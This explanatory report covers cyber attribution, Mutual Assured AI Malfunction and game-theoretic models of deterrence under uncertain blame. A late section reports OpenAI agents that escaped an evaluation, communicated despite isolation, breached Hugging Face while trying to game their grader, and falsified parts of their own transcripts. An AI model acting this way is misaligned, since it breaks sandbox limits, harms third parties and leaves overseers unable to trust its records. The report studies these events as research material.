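# The cyber attribution problem and AI deterrence

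## What is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and where does the identity of an attacker matter in it?

In the study of cyber conflict, attribution means establishing, with a stated degree of confidence, who carried out or ordered an attack on a computer system. It is often slow and seldom certain. Governments care about it because a threat to retaliate is much less effective against an attacker who expects to stay anonymous.

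In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper is about what states will do when one of them comes close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect rivals to sabotage the project, or threaten to, and they think the threat could keep states from trying to build it. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD). Much of the sabotage they have in mind would be carried out through computer networks, so the attribution problem applies here too. How much it matters depends on what kind of deterrence MAIM is.

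### Denial and punishment

Karl Mueller's *Conventional Deterrence Redux* (2018) describes deterrence as getting someone not to do something because they expect that doing it would leave them worse off. There are two main ways to do this. Deterrence by denial makes the act look likely to fail. In an example from Patrick Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, a thief will probably pass over a parked car that has a camera overhead, an anti-theft device and nothing worth taking on the seats. Deterrence by punishment leaves the act possible but threatens a penalty for it. A driver on an empty road could easily speed, but keeps to the limit because of the fine.

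Only deterrence by punishment requires the deterrer to know who the attacker is. A speeding fine works only if somebody can read the number plate, whereas an anti-theft device works on any thief, even one the owner never identifies.

Mueller adds some cautions that bear on MAIM. Denial and punishment are hard to separate in practice, since stopping an enemy nearly always hurts it too. Deterrence also depends on what the party that might act believes will happen. Destroying an opponent's means of attack may solve the problem, but Mueller, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, calls that brute force and reserves the word deterrence for cases where the opponent could still act but decides not to.

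Nuclear deterrence relies heavily on the threat of punishment, so in principle the defender needs to know who attacked. In practice, Cold War planners could largely take the attacker's identity for granted. Martin Libicki's 2009 RAND monograph, *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar*, explains why. For a time the United States had only one nuclear-armed opponent, and even in a hard case such as a suitcase bomb, the radioactive residue would have given investigators pretty good hints. Cyberattacks offer much less evidence. Libicki points out that an attacker can work from a cybercafé, an open Wi-Fi connection or a stranger's hijacked computer, needs no rare machinery and leaves almost no distinctive physical trace. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) quotes William Lynn's remark, made when he was US deputy secretary of defense, that a missile "comes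 with a return address" and a computer virus generally does not.

### What the proposal says

In proposing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state watching a rival race toward superintelligence fears two outcomes, both of which threaten its survival. The rival may keep control of what it builds and be able to dominate everyone else, or it may lose control and endanger everyone, including itself.

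Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain the first of these fears in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers might quickly develop new weapons, including missile defenses good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. They emphasize speed more than any single weapon, because such a state could develop and field each new breakthrough before others caught up. Promises would not remove the fear. In their example, an American assurance that the system was only for peaceful use would not reassure Russia.

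The route they find most plausible is an intelligence recursion, their term for AI systems doing AI research and development with full autonomy, each generation designing the next. A lead of a few months could then widen until nobody could close it. Because humans would oversee little of the process, the two authors also think a recursion is a likely way to lose control, and they expect one to alarm even a state's allies.

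A recursion is the clearest example of what the proposal calls a destabilizing AI project. But *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that the original paper does not define the red line precisely, though its appendix lists some critical capabilities: highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Hendrycks later gave the more concrete example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research.

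Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such projects are easy to damage. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in datacenters that they say are too large, and give off too much heat, to put underground easily. They describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, and they think powerful states could cut off the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. A developer that tried to fix these weaknesses would have less money and time for the race.

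Together, the fear and the fragility lead to the central prediction that a state bidding for AI dominance should expect its project to be disabled if any one rival finds the risk unacceptable. This requires no coalition or treaty. As an invented example, suppose three rivals are watching a project and each independently has a 40 percent chance of deciding to sabotage it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent. Independence is a generous assumption, because real rivals would watch one another and might well wait for someone else to act first. Still, each additional capable and frightened state worsens the project's prospects, and the builder can estimate the risk without knowing which state will act.

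MAIM also reverses the usual roles. In ordinary cyber deterrence, a network's owner makes threats to deter hackers. Under MAIM, the would-be hacker makes threats to deter a rival from building a certain kind of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore describe it as preemption, whereas MAD was built around retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME essay by MAIM's original authors, however, says the United States should make clear that a rival's destabilizing project "will provoke retaliation." Here, retaliation means a response to the project itself, whether or not it has harmed anyone yet.

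A threat to wreck the project is deterrence by denial, as defined above, and MIRI classifies it that way. Actually wrecking the project is closer to Mueller's brute force, unless it also serves to warn the builder of worse to come. Under the proposal, it is meant to serve as such a warning, which requires an escalation ladder of increasingly severe actions.

### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a ranked series of hostile steps. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe five and give examples of each.

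The lowest step of escalation is espionage. Intelligence agencies collect details of a rival's AI projects, partly to know what to hit later. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that at most companies, a single undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in the workplace messaging service Slack would be enough to get in. Spying does no damage in itself, but the victim could mistake it for a cyberattack, as James Acton (2020) warns in the case of nuclear forces in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*.

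Covert sabotage comes next. An insider, planted or blackmailed, tampers with training data, an AI chip factory, or the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves). Or hackers degrade the training process a little at a time, so the finished model is mediocre. "Superintelligence Strategy" cites as a precedent Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program.

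If subtler methods fail, a state can move to overt cyberattacks, for instance on the systems that cool a datacenter's chips or on a nearby power plant. An attack is overt if the victim can see that it has been attacked, but the attacker may still be anonymous.

Kinetic attacks, meaning physical strikes on datacenters, are higher on the escalation ladder. "Superintelligence Strategy" says that some leaders may consider them but that they are probably unnecessary. Unlike many cyberattacks, a missile strike would reveal who launched it.

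The highest step is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI or escalates in the ways already established between military rivals. MIRI observes that this step moves from deterrence by denial to deterrence by punishment. The state now threatens to make its rival regret the AI project even if it succeeds, rather than to make the project fail.

MIRI gives two reasons for a state to escalate gradually rather than start with whatever works best. A gradual approach gives the other side a chance to back down, and a saboteur who is unsure how well milder methods work can try them before deciding whether anything harsher is necessary. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states would use escalating interventions to communicate their growing discomfort with a rival's activity and show that they are willing to go further.

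### Open threats and hidden attacks

This last purpose is hard to reconcile with another part of the proposal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that deterrence requires each side's readiness to maim to be common knowledge. Each side must know that the other is ready, know that the other knows the same about it, and so on. They want AI powers to clarify the escalation ladder in advance, much as nuclear rivals once did, so that nobody misreads a maiming attack and escalates for no reason. A government that finds hackers in the cooling system of its largest datacenter should be able to recognize a move against an AI project and not mistake it for the start of a war.

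*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states expand their stock of cyberattacks against AI projects so that they can avoid using missiles. It lists poisoned data, corrupted weights, interference with the software that handles faulty chips, and damage to cooling or power. Some of these attacks are appealing partly because they leave few overt signs of intrusion and so cause little diplomatic fallout.

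Sabotage of AI training can be hard to distinguish from ordinary failure. Training runs are non-deterministic, which means that the same procedure carried out twice can give somewhat different results, and their outcomes are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong. A centrifuge can be checked against its rated speed, but a developer whose new model disappoints has no such fixed standard. The cause could be poor data, failed chips, an engineer's mistake, a method that did not work as well at a larger scale, or sabotage. A clever saboteur would try to make the sabotage look like one of the other causes.

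The two recommendations do not flatly contradict each other, because a state can announce that it will sabotage dangerous projects without ever admitting to a particular attack. The policy then becomes common knowledge, while the individual acts stay secret. Intelligence services are used to working in roughly this way.

But the stated reason for common knowledge was to prevent anyone from misreading an attack, and concealment does affect that. Perfectly hidden sabotage won't be taken for an act of war, but it won't serve as a warning either, because the developer sees only a bad training run, fixes what it can and starts again. An attack that is only partly discovered may be worse. Engineers might find unfamiliar code months after the damage, with no indication of who put it there, what the intruder objected to or whether more attacks are coming. Hendrycks and Khoja write that when other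 communication has failed, early escalations "themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed." That works only if the recipient notices the message, and it helps a good deal to know who sent it. A saboteur that wants to be understood therefore has to start leaving signs at some point as it escalates.

### Three questions about who did what

Arguments about MAIM and identity tend to run together three questions, which different people ask at different moments and answer with different evidence.

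Before anything has happened, a state considering sabotage needs to know who is building a dangerous AI project. It looks for the answer through spying, inspections if the rival allows them, and the visible size of datacenters. Observability is how well one state can see what another's AI project is doing, and it gives Jason Ross Arnold's essay for AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, its title. The hard part is usually learning what is running inside a datacenter, rather than whose it is, since it stands on somebody's territory.

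When a model disappoints or a cooling system fails, the builder has to work out whether sabotage was the cause. Baliga and colleagues count this as part of the attribution problem and distinguish two errors: a false alarm, in which the victim perceives an attack that didn't happen, and a detection failure, in which it misses one that did. Both errors are easy to make in AI training, because runs also go badly without sabotage.

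Once the builder is satisfied that somebody attacked it, it also has to work out who. The danger here is misattribution, which means blaming a party that did not do it. Baliga and colleagues call this misidentification. Under MAIM there are many suspects, because any rival with the means and enough fear could have attacked, and according to Hendrycks and Khoja, a reckless enough recursion would frighten the builder's allies as well.

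Attribution means determining whether a failure was sabotage and, if so, who was responsible. It does not include finding dangerous projects. Critics say that MAIM lacks reliable attribution, and Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it does not depend on attribution. Both sides are discussing the builder's ability to identify sabotage of its own project. A government might have good satellite pictures of every large datacenter in the world, and well-placed spies in several of them, and still be unable to tell whether its own failed training run was caused by an enemy or a bug.

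## How do investigators establish who carried out a cyberattack, and how sure can they be?

Investigators can rarely identify who carried out a cyberattack from computer evidence alone. They combine it with other intelligence, weigh several explanations and reach a judgment in which they may be more or less confident. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes this process in detail, drawing on security companies' published reports and interviews with people who do attribution work.

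Rid and Buchanan consider three common assumptions about attribution too limited, though not wrong. The first is that attribution is a technical problem that the internet's design makes almost insoluble. The second is that a case is either solved or unsolved, depending on whether the trail leads to the culprit or stops at a forged network address. The third is that finding the evidence is the hard part and its meaning will then be obvious. Rid and Buchanan hold that attribution "is what states make of it." The quality of the answer depends on the skill, time and political attention that a government invests, and each government decides for itself when it is sure enough to act.

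### From the break-in to the culprit

Rid and Buchanan's Q Model divides attribution into three layers. On the technical layer, analysts ask how the intruders got in, what code they ran and which machines they used to control it. On the operational layer, analysts compare these forensic findings with other intelligence and the political background, and develop competing hypotheses about what sort of operation it was and what sort of attacker could have mounted it. On the strategic layer, senior analysts and political leaders ask who was responsible and why. They are also supposed to look for weaknesses in the answer, and if enough is at stake, they may have a second team repeat the whole investigation.

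Investigators do not have to work in that order. An investigation usually starts with a technical sign, such as a file that matches known malware, but it can also start with a spy's tip or a political crisis. Technicians may also return to the logs because of a new hypothesis. The investigators Rid and Buchanan consulted were all skeptical of checklists.

Uncertainty tends to grow as investigators move from how an attack was carried out to who ordered it and why, because computers record less of the evidence for those questions. Logs may show exactly how an intruder entered a network, but they seldom show the motive. Analysts have to fill the gap with assumptions, and they may favor the answer their superiors expect. In Rid and Buchanan's hypothetical example, Saudi investigators trace an attack to Shia activists inside the kingdom and conclude, on too little evidence, that Iran ordered it.

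Having more sources helps investigators attribute an attack. Intelligence agencies call the range of sources available to an investigation its aperture. Rid and Buchanan's main example is Moonlight Maze, a spying operation discovered in 1998. The intruders had broken into the US Defense Department, the Energy Department, NASA and several universities, among others, and taken material ranging from helmet designs to atmospheric data. The case initially overwhelmed the FBI. In early 1999 the Defense Department began to help, adding intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which analysts checked for newly installed communications equipment. This additional intelligence allowed the investigators to attribute the operation to the Russian government with what Rid and Buchanan call a reasonable level of certainty. Their account relies on interviews with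 former members of the investigation, so outsiders cannot easily judge how strong the case was.

Rid and Buchanan think that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. Private companies can do excellent technical work, but they can't gather intelligence as states do, such as by tapping a foreign ministry's telephones.

Somebody also has to think an investigation is worth the trouble. Rid and Buchanan observe that the resources devoted to an investigation depend largely on the damage, and that a company may not trace a break-in that seems to have done no harm. An AI developer whose training run has merely produced disappointing results may never investigate.

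### Which clues are easy to fake

Attackers often reuse servers to save money and effort, which lets investigators link one operation to another. A rented server may also leave registration records with the hosting company. But the server may have been hijacked, so its address proves little by itself.

Programmers also reuse code, which can be strong evidence of who wrote a program if the code is rare. Tools that everybody uses are almost worthless as clues. Researchers were reasonably certain that whoever wrote Stuxnet also wrote Duqu, a spying program, because the two shared important modules that few people could have obtained.

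Working hours are much easier to fake, since an attacker can work odd hours or change a computer's clock. Rid and Buchanan say investigators nevertheless widely use them to corroborate what they already suspect. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five officers of the Chinese army's Unit 61398 with hacking American organizations. According to the indictment, the officers set their malware's control systems to check for instructions only at certain times, and switched them off at lunch, overnight and on weekends. The schedule matched business hours in Shanghai.

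Language is also fairly easy to fake. The Russian security company Kaspersky found Spanish computer settings in a spying program called Careto, along with slang that it thought a non-native speaker would be unlikely to use, but a careful impostor could have planted both.

Attackers' mistakes are often the best evidence. A leader of the hacking group Anonymous once forgot to turn on the anonymizing service Tor before logging in to a chat system that the FBI had compromised, which revealed a real network address. Rid and Buchanan write that the most convincing published evidence generally came from an operator's slip or failure to think about forensics. They expect adversaries to keep making mistakes, but they could study only cases in which somebody had found enough to publish, so their sample would omit an attacker who made none.

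The skill an attack requires is the hardest clue to fake, because a group cannot show more skill than it has, though it can show less. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of the equipment at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, used four or five previously unknown software flaws, and probably needed centrifuges of the same model for testing. Rid and Buchanan conclude that no non-state group, and few governments, could have done all that. Richard Clarke, a former US counterterrorism official, thought the code looked as if a team of Washington lawyers had supervised it, because it checked so carefully that it had reached the right target.

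Attackers can exploit investigators' reliance on such clues by planting false ones, a tactic known as a false flag. On February 9, 2018, malware later named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the organizers' website and Wi-Fi during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Some security companies saw similarities to the work of North Korean hackers, while others pointed toward China or Russia. In March, Kaspersky showed that the attackers had copied a piece of metadata from North Korean malware. Such metadata normally records which tools were used to build a program, but in this case it did not match the code. The mismatch showed that the metadata was forged but did not identify the attackers. On October 19, 2020, more than two and a half years after the ceremony, the U.S. Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

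Governments often keep their best evidence secret, since publishing it can show an adversary how they got it. Even the 2014 indictment, which was unusually specific about what the officers stole and when, contained few forensic details. Rid and Buchanan point out that the security company Mandiant had published a more detailed report on the same unit 15 months earlier. Both writers favor greater openness, partly because outside experts can then test and improve an attribution, and they want governments to state their confidence using words that express probability.

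### How long attribution takes, and how often it is wrong

Three well-known cases give some idea of how quickly investigators can attribute an attack. In 2014 hackers stole and destroyed data at the film studio Sony Pictures. In 2017 the destructive program NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. In the SolarWinds case, spies hid malicious code in updates to widely used network management software.

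| Case | Attack | Discovery | US government names a culprit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | Destruction of data on November 24, 2014, after weeks inside the network | November 24, 2014 | December 19, 2014: North Korea |
| NotPetya | June 27, 2017 | June 27, 2017 | February 15, 2018: the Russian military |
| SolarWinds | Intruders inside the company by September 2019 | December 2020 | April 15, 2021: Russia's foreign intelligence service |

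The time from discovering an attack to officially naming the attacker ranged from under four weeks to nearly eight months. Analysts may have known who was responsible sooner, because governments also choose when to announce it. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya within days, and US agencies said in early January 2021 that the SolarWinds operation was probably Russian.

The Sony and NotPetya attacks were obvious, but SolarWinds went undetected for more than a year, and Stuxnet for longer. Researchers discovered the main version of Stuxnet in July 2010, and Rid and Buchanan report that later analysis traced the earliest versions to November 2005. Stuxnet wore out centrifuges over months or years, so they seemed to be breaking down on their own. Stuxnet is a better guide than Sony to what covert sabotage of an AI project might look like.

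Nobody has a good estimate of how often attributions are wrong, because culprits rarely confess and governments are most likely to publish the cases they feel sure about. Mistaken suspicions do occur. In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible military action against Iraq, intruders broke into Defense Department computers, and some officials suspected Iraq. Investigators identified the hackers as two teenagers in California and a young Israeli before anyone retaliated.

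The record of attribution is better than cyberspace's reputation for anonymity suggests. Egloff, a researcher at ETH Zürich, writes in *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* that the process remains tedious, but that states have become better at it and have attributed much of the significant activity. Rid and Buchanan reach a similar conclusion, but add that the quality of an attribution falls if investigators lack skilled people or time, or if the adversary is good at hiding. They warn that in a serious crisis, political developments may outpace the investigation.

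### What the attacker meant to do

Even a correct attribution does not establish what the attacker intended. Rid and Buchanan say that, as a rule of thumb, saboteurs try to cause direct damage, while spies try to avoid it because it would expose them. But an attack may do more or less harm than the attacker wanted. In 2012, malware called Shamoon disabled 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Executives suspected that the real target was the systems that control oil production, and that the attackers had failed to reach them.

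The opposite can happen when spies explore a network they do not understand and break something by accident. Rid and Buchanan give the example of a small power outage caused by hackers. It might be a warning shot, a failed attempt at a much larger attack or a blunder during reconnaissance. A government could know exactly which foreign unit was responsible and still not know which of these had happened. To find out, it would need evidence of the attackers' plans, probably from intercepted messages or a human source.

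### What AI has changed by late 2026

AI makes some of the weaker clues even less reliable. A language model can write comments in fluent Korean, work during another country's office hours and imitate the way a particular group writes code. Language and working hours were already easy to forge, so AI may matter more by helping attackers make their forgeries consistent. Kaspersky caught the Olympic Destroyer forgery because one part of the file did not match the rest, and an attacker could now ask a model to look for such mismatches before using the malware.

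The technical skill shown in an attack, once the hardest clue to fake, has also lost some of its value as evidence of who was responsible. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which describes tests of OpenAI models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI reported that both models named in the title broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The conditions favored the models: AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards, no defenders were fighting back, and a setup error gave the models extra initial access. Still, if a few hundred dollars can buy skills that once took an expert team, a sophisticated break-in is weaker evidence that one of a handful of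 governments was behind it.

This applies less to attacks that require things a hacking model would not supply. Stuxnet's developers, for example, needed inside knowledge of one Iranian plant and probably the right centrifuges. An attack that depends on secret details of one AI developer's training system would likewise suggest a spy, an insider or a very good intelligence service.

Attackers are also starting to use the same tools. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about widely available AI hacking frameworks, which attackers combine with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. The agency said these tools gave typical attackers no new capabilities. Because so many attackers share the tools, finding one in an attack gives investigators little evidence of who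 carried it out.

AI companies' records are a new source of evidence. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its Claude models to carry out most of a spying campaign against about thirty organizations. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. A victim normally sees only what happens on its own network, whereas Anthropic could see the attackers' instructions and many of their targets together. But outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had released almost none of the technical details needed to check its account, and the company did not explain publicly how it had connected the group to the Chinese government. AI companies also have no such records when attackers run an open model on their own machines, and if attackers buy access through a reseller, the records may not identify the real customer.

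When AI agents carry out an attack, investigators may need to identify the model behind them as well as the culprit. In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents but named no culprit, and the company did not know which model had powered the agents. Hugging Face also used an AI model in its investigation to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, finishing in hours what would usually have taken days.

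The attacker was a set of OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the compromise to July 11–13 and says it found the connection on July 20, while investigating suspicious activity on its own systems. Its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had also found an OpenAI hostname and the same outside account. OpenAI announced the connection the day after finding it. This attribution was very quick compared with those in the table above, but it depended on the responsible organization exchanging information with the victim, which a state engaged in covert sabotage would not do.

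Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored so that they could cheat on it. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI calls their actions unintended. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

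OpenAI may still be responsible through negligence. Its report says that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and that staff traced the activity to the evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) says that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real-world systems during security evaluations that summer.

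The agents' own records were not entirely reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts the team evaluated. The falsifications were small, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated grader rather than human investigators. Future investigators will still have to check whether an AI system has edited its own log.

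If the agents had broken into a Chinese AI laboratory instead, investigators there might have correctly traced the attack to OpenAI. They would then have had to work out whether anyone at the company or in the US government had ordered it. The best evidence that nobody had was in the agents' transcripts, which OpenAI held.

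## What does doubt about the attacker do to the threat of retaliation?

A state considering an attack can compare its gain with the loss it should expect from retaliation. The expected loss is the damage retaliation would do multiplied by the chance that the victim correctly blames the attacker and retaliates. Suppose the attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 30 from retaliation. The threat deters only if that chance exceeds one third. At 50 percent the attacker expects to lose 15 and has reason to hold back, but at 20 percent it expects to lose only 6, so it still expects to gain by attacking.

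A victim that is bad at attribution can try to compensate by threatening harsher retaliation. If an attacker gains 10 from an attack and has a 20 percent chance of being identified, retaliation would have to do more than 50 in damage to deter it. But the attacker has to believe that the victim would do that much damage on weak evidence, and harsher retaliation also does more harm if the victim blames the wrong party.

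Punishment also deters only to the extent that attacking makes it more likely. Suppose the victim punishes a state 50 percent of the time when the state attacks and, because of false alarms, 20 percent of the time when nobody has attacked. Attacking then adds only 30 percentage points to the risk. With a penalty of 30, the added expected penalty is 9, which is less than the gain of 10, so the state attacks.

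Baliga and colleagues show that the chance of blaming the right attacker depends on what the other suspects are doing, as well as on the quality of the forensics. The arithmetic above accounts only for the forensics.

### A model with several suspects

Their model has one defender and any number of potential attackers. At most one of them, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. Each potential attacker knows how much it would gain from an attack, relative to the harm it would suffer from retaliation. The defender doesn't know this, but it knows roughly how aggressive each one tends to be.

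The defender sees only a noisy signal of what the attacker did. The signal stands for all the defender's evidence, such as which systems the intruder hit, which servers the attack came from and how the code was written. One possible signal looks like normal activity. The others suggest an attack and may point to a culprit, with varying reliability. The defender combines the signal with its prior estimate of how likely each suspect was to attack, and calculates the probability that each is guilty.

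In the model by Baliga and colleagues, a defender gains *y* from retaliating but loses 1 if the suspect is innocent. If the suspect is guilty with probability β, retaliation is worth *y* − (1 − β) on average, so the defender retaliates when β is greater than 1 − *y*. A defender with *y* = 0.25 has to be more than 75 percent sure that the suspect is guilty.

In equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Each attacker attacks when its gain exceeds the added risk of punishment, and the defender has correct beliefs about how often each one attacks. Baliga and colleagues prove that there is exactly one such equilibrium.

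### Why one aggressor emboldens the rest

Suppose a victim knows that either A or B attacked it. Its evidence names the true culprit 80 percent of the time and the wrong one 20 percent of the time, and it retaliates if it is at least 75 percent confident. At first it considers A and B equally likely to attack. If the evidence points to B, the probability that B is guilty is

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

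and the victim punishes B. Now suppose A has become the usual suspect, so that before looking at the evidence the victim thinks there is an 80 percent chance that A did it. The same evidence against B now gives

0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

and B goes free.

The forensics are as good as before, but B's incentives have changed. In the first case, B had an 80 percent chance of a penalty of 30, for an expected loss of 24. In the second, B risks no penalty. If the evidence points to B, the victim is too unsure to act, and if it points to A, the victim is 94 percent sure of A and punishes the wrong state. B therefore gains from an attack worth 10 to it, which the expected loss of 24 would have outweighed in the first case.

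Baliga and colleagues call this effect strategic complementarity: when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too, because the victim is more likely to blame that attacker for what they do. The effect is limited because suspicion depends on how often each suspect attacks relative to the rest. If A and B both attack twice as often, neither becomes less suspect. If the victim blamed A for everything, B would attack until blaming A no longer made sense.

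Doubt about who attacked is a problem for any government that deters its adversaries one at a time. In 2018 the US Defense Department chose to focus on China and Russia. Baliga and colleagues argue that neglecting other attackers encourages them, and that when those others attack more, less suspicion falls on China and Russia.

The model also helps explain which states other attackers impersonate. In a version where one attacker can plant false flags, that attacker prefers to imitate an aggressive state, because the victim will readily believe the evidence. It also prefers a state whose attacks are easy to detect and identify, because evidence pointing to such a state is usually right, which makes a forgery more convincing. Baliga and colleagues cite Russian hackers' use of Iranian tools in the Middle East and the forged North Korean clues at the 2018 Olympics.

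### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Baliga and colleagues find that the effect of better attribution on deterrence depends on which errors it removes. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, published in The National Interest, they say that a technical improvement strengthens deterrence only if it makes the defender more willing to retaliate.

Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, because any sign of an attack then becomes more credible. Detecting attacks that the defender used to miss also strengthens it, provided that the newly detected attacks can be clearly attributed, or that the defender remains at least as good at telling culprits apart.

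The model also implies that, for deterrence, missing an attack can be better than detecting it and remaining unsure who did it. Baliga and colleagues apply this to the teenagers' break-ins of 1998, which some US officials had suspected were Iraqi. If the possibility of such hackers makes Washington too unsure to punish a real Iraqi attack, Washington would deter Iraq better if it could not detect the teenagers at all. A network's owner would still want to know about the intruders in order to remove them.

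Better detection can therefore backfire if the newly detected attacks are hard to attribute. In a hypothetical example, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the potential attackers, and Iran retaliates when it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. It then learns to detect them all, but the ones it used to miss look like Saudi attacks.

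| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli attacks that Iran misses | 1 in 3 | None |
| Iran's confidence when evidence points to Israel | 76% | 67% |
| Iran's confidence when evidence points to Saudi Arabia | 100% | 50% |
| Iran retaliates | In both cases | Never |
| Israel attacks when it has the opportunity | 80% of the time | Always |
| Saudi Arabia attacks when it has the opportunity | 50% of the time | Always |

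Iran first loses confidence in its evidence against Saudi Arabia, since an Israeli attack could have produced it. Saudi Arabia no longer fears retaliation, so it attacks more. Some Saudi attacks have always looked Israeli, so Iran also becomes less sure of its evidence against Israel, and eventually it retaliates against neither. Such a collapse is possible, but the numbers were chosen to produce a dramatic one and don't measure how likely it is.

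Better attribution can also weaken deterrence. Baliga and colleagues imagine that the United States retaliates against apparent North Korean attacks if it is at least 50 percent sure they are real. It then discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, but can find it in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. Finding the snippet makes the United States certain, but not finding it gives more reason to suspect a false alarm, and the United States then retaliates after such ambiguous evidence one third of the time instead of two thirds. North Korea's chance of attacking rises from 25 to 33 percent, even though the United States has strictly better information than before.

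These results assume that attackers know how good the defender's attribution is. A secret improvement can only help the defender, because it makes retaliation more accurate without changing how anyone else behaves, but it won't deter any additional attacks.

### Committing in advance

A government decides whether to retaliate after the attack has happened. At that point, it weighs the benefit of punishing a suspect against the risk of punishing the wrong one, and it has no reason to count the attacks that a firmer policy would have prevented. If it can commit to a policy beforehand, for example through a military doctrine or by giving commanders authority to respond, it can take those attacks into account.

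Baliga and colleagues find that a defender that can commit to a response in advance retaliates more after at least some signals, and that every potential attacker then attacks less or equally often. The best commitment can also mean retaliating less after other signals. In one of their examples, the defender may receive either strong or ambiguous evidence. Without commitment, it retaliates half the time after each. With commitment, it retaliates three quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after ambiguous evidence. It holds back after ambiguous evidence because the firmer threat prevents many real attacks, so a larger share of the ambiguous signals are false alarms. Wolitzky told SciTechDaily that the best doctrine would commit a country to retaliate more after "the clearest signals."

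This counts against a proposal by Richard Clarke and Robert Knake to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack from their territory. A state that always blamed the country where the server is located would be easy to trick. Baliga and colleagues would also direct the extra threats at the adversaries that are easiest to deter, which may not be the most aggressive. An additional threat has more effect on a state whose attacks are easy to attribute, or that is close to deciding against them, than on one that would attack anyway.

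Doubt about who attacked also affects how a victim retaliates. In the model, adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's options always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it. An uncertain defender may use the milder weapon where it would otherwise have risked the harsher one, and attackers expect this. This result is a poor argument for threatening nuclear retaliation for a data breach. Baliga and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out some of the harms of making such threats normal. The model also ends after the defender retaliates, so it doesn't account for further retaliation.

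### When tolerating an attack is the best choice

Baliga and colleagues assume that a victim would want to retaliate if it knew who was responsible. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption. Its blame game has one potential attacker and one victim. If the attacker strikes, the victim decides whether to blame the attacker, and blame can include punishment.

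An attacker is vulnerable if blame would hurt it, perhaps because the victim can hit back or because exposure would damage the attacker's position abroad. Blaming an attacker that is not vulnerable has no effect on it and harms the victim, for example by making the victim look weak. A knowledgeable victim can attribute the attack and knows whether blame would hurt the attacker. Any other victim has to guess. Staying silent also harms the victim, and the harm grows with public anger.

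Let *v* be the probability, in an unsure victim's estimate, that the attacker is vulnerable. The victim should blame the attacker if

*v* > (*C* − *n*) / (*g* + *C*)

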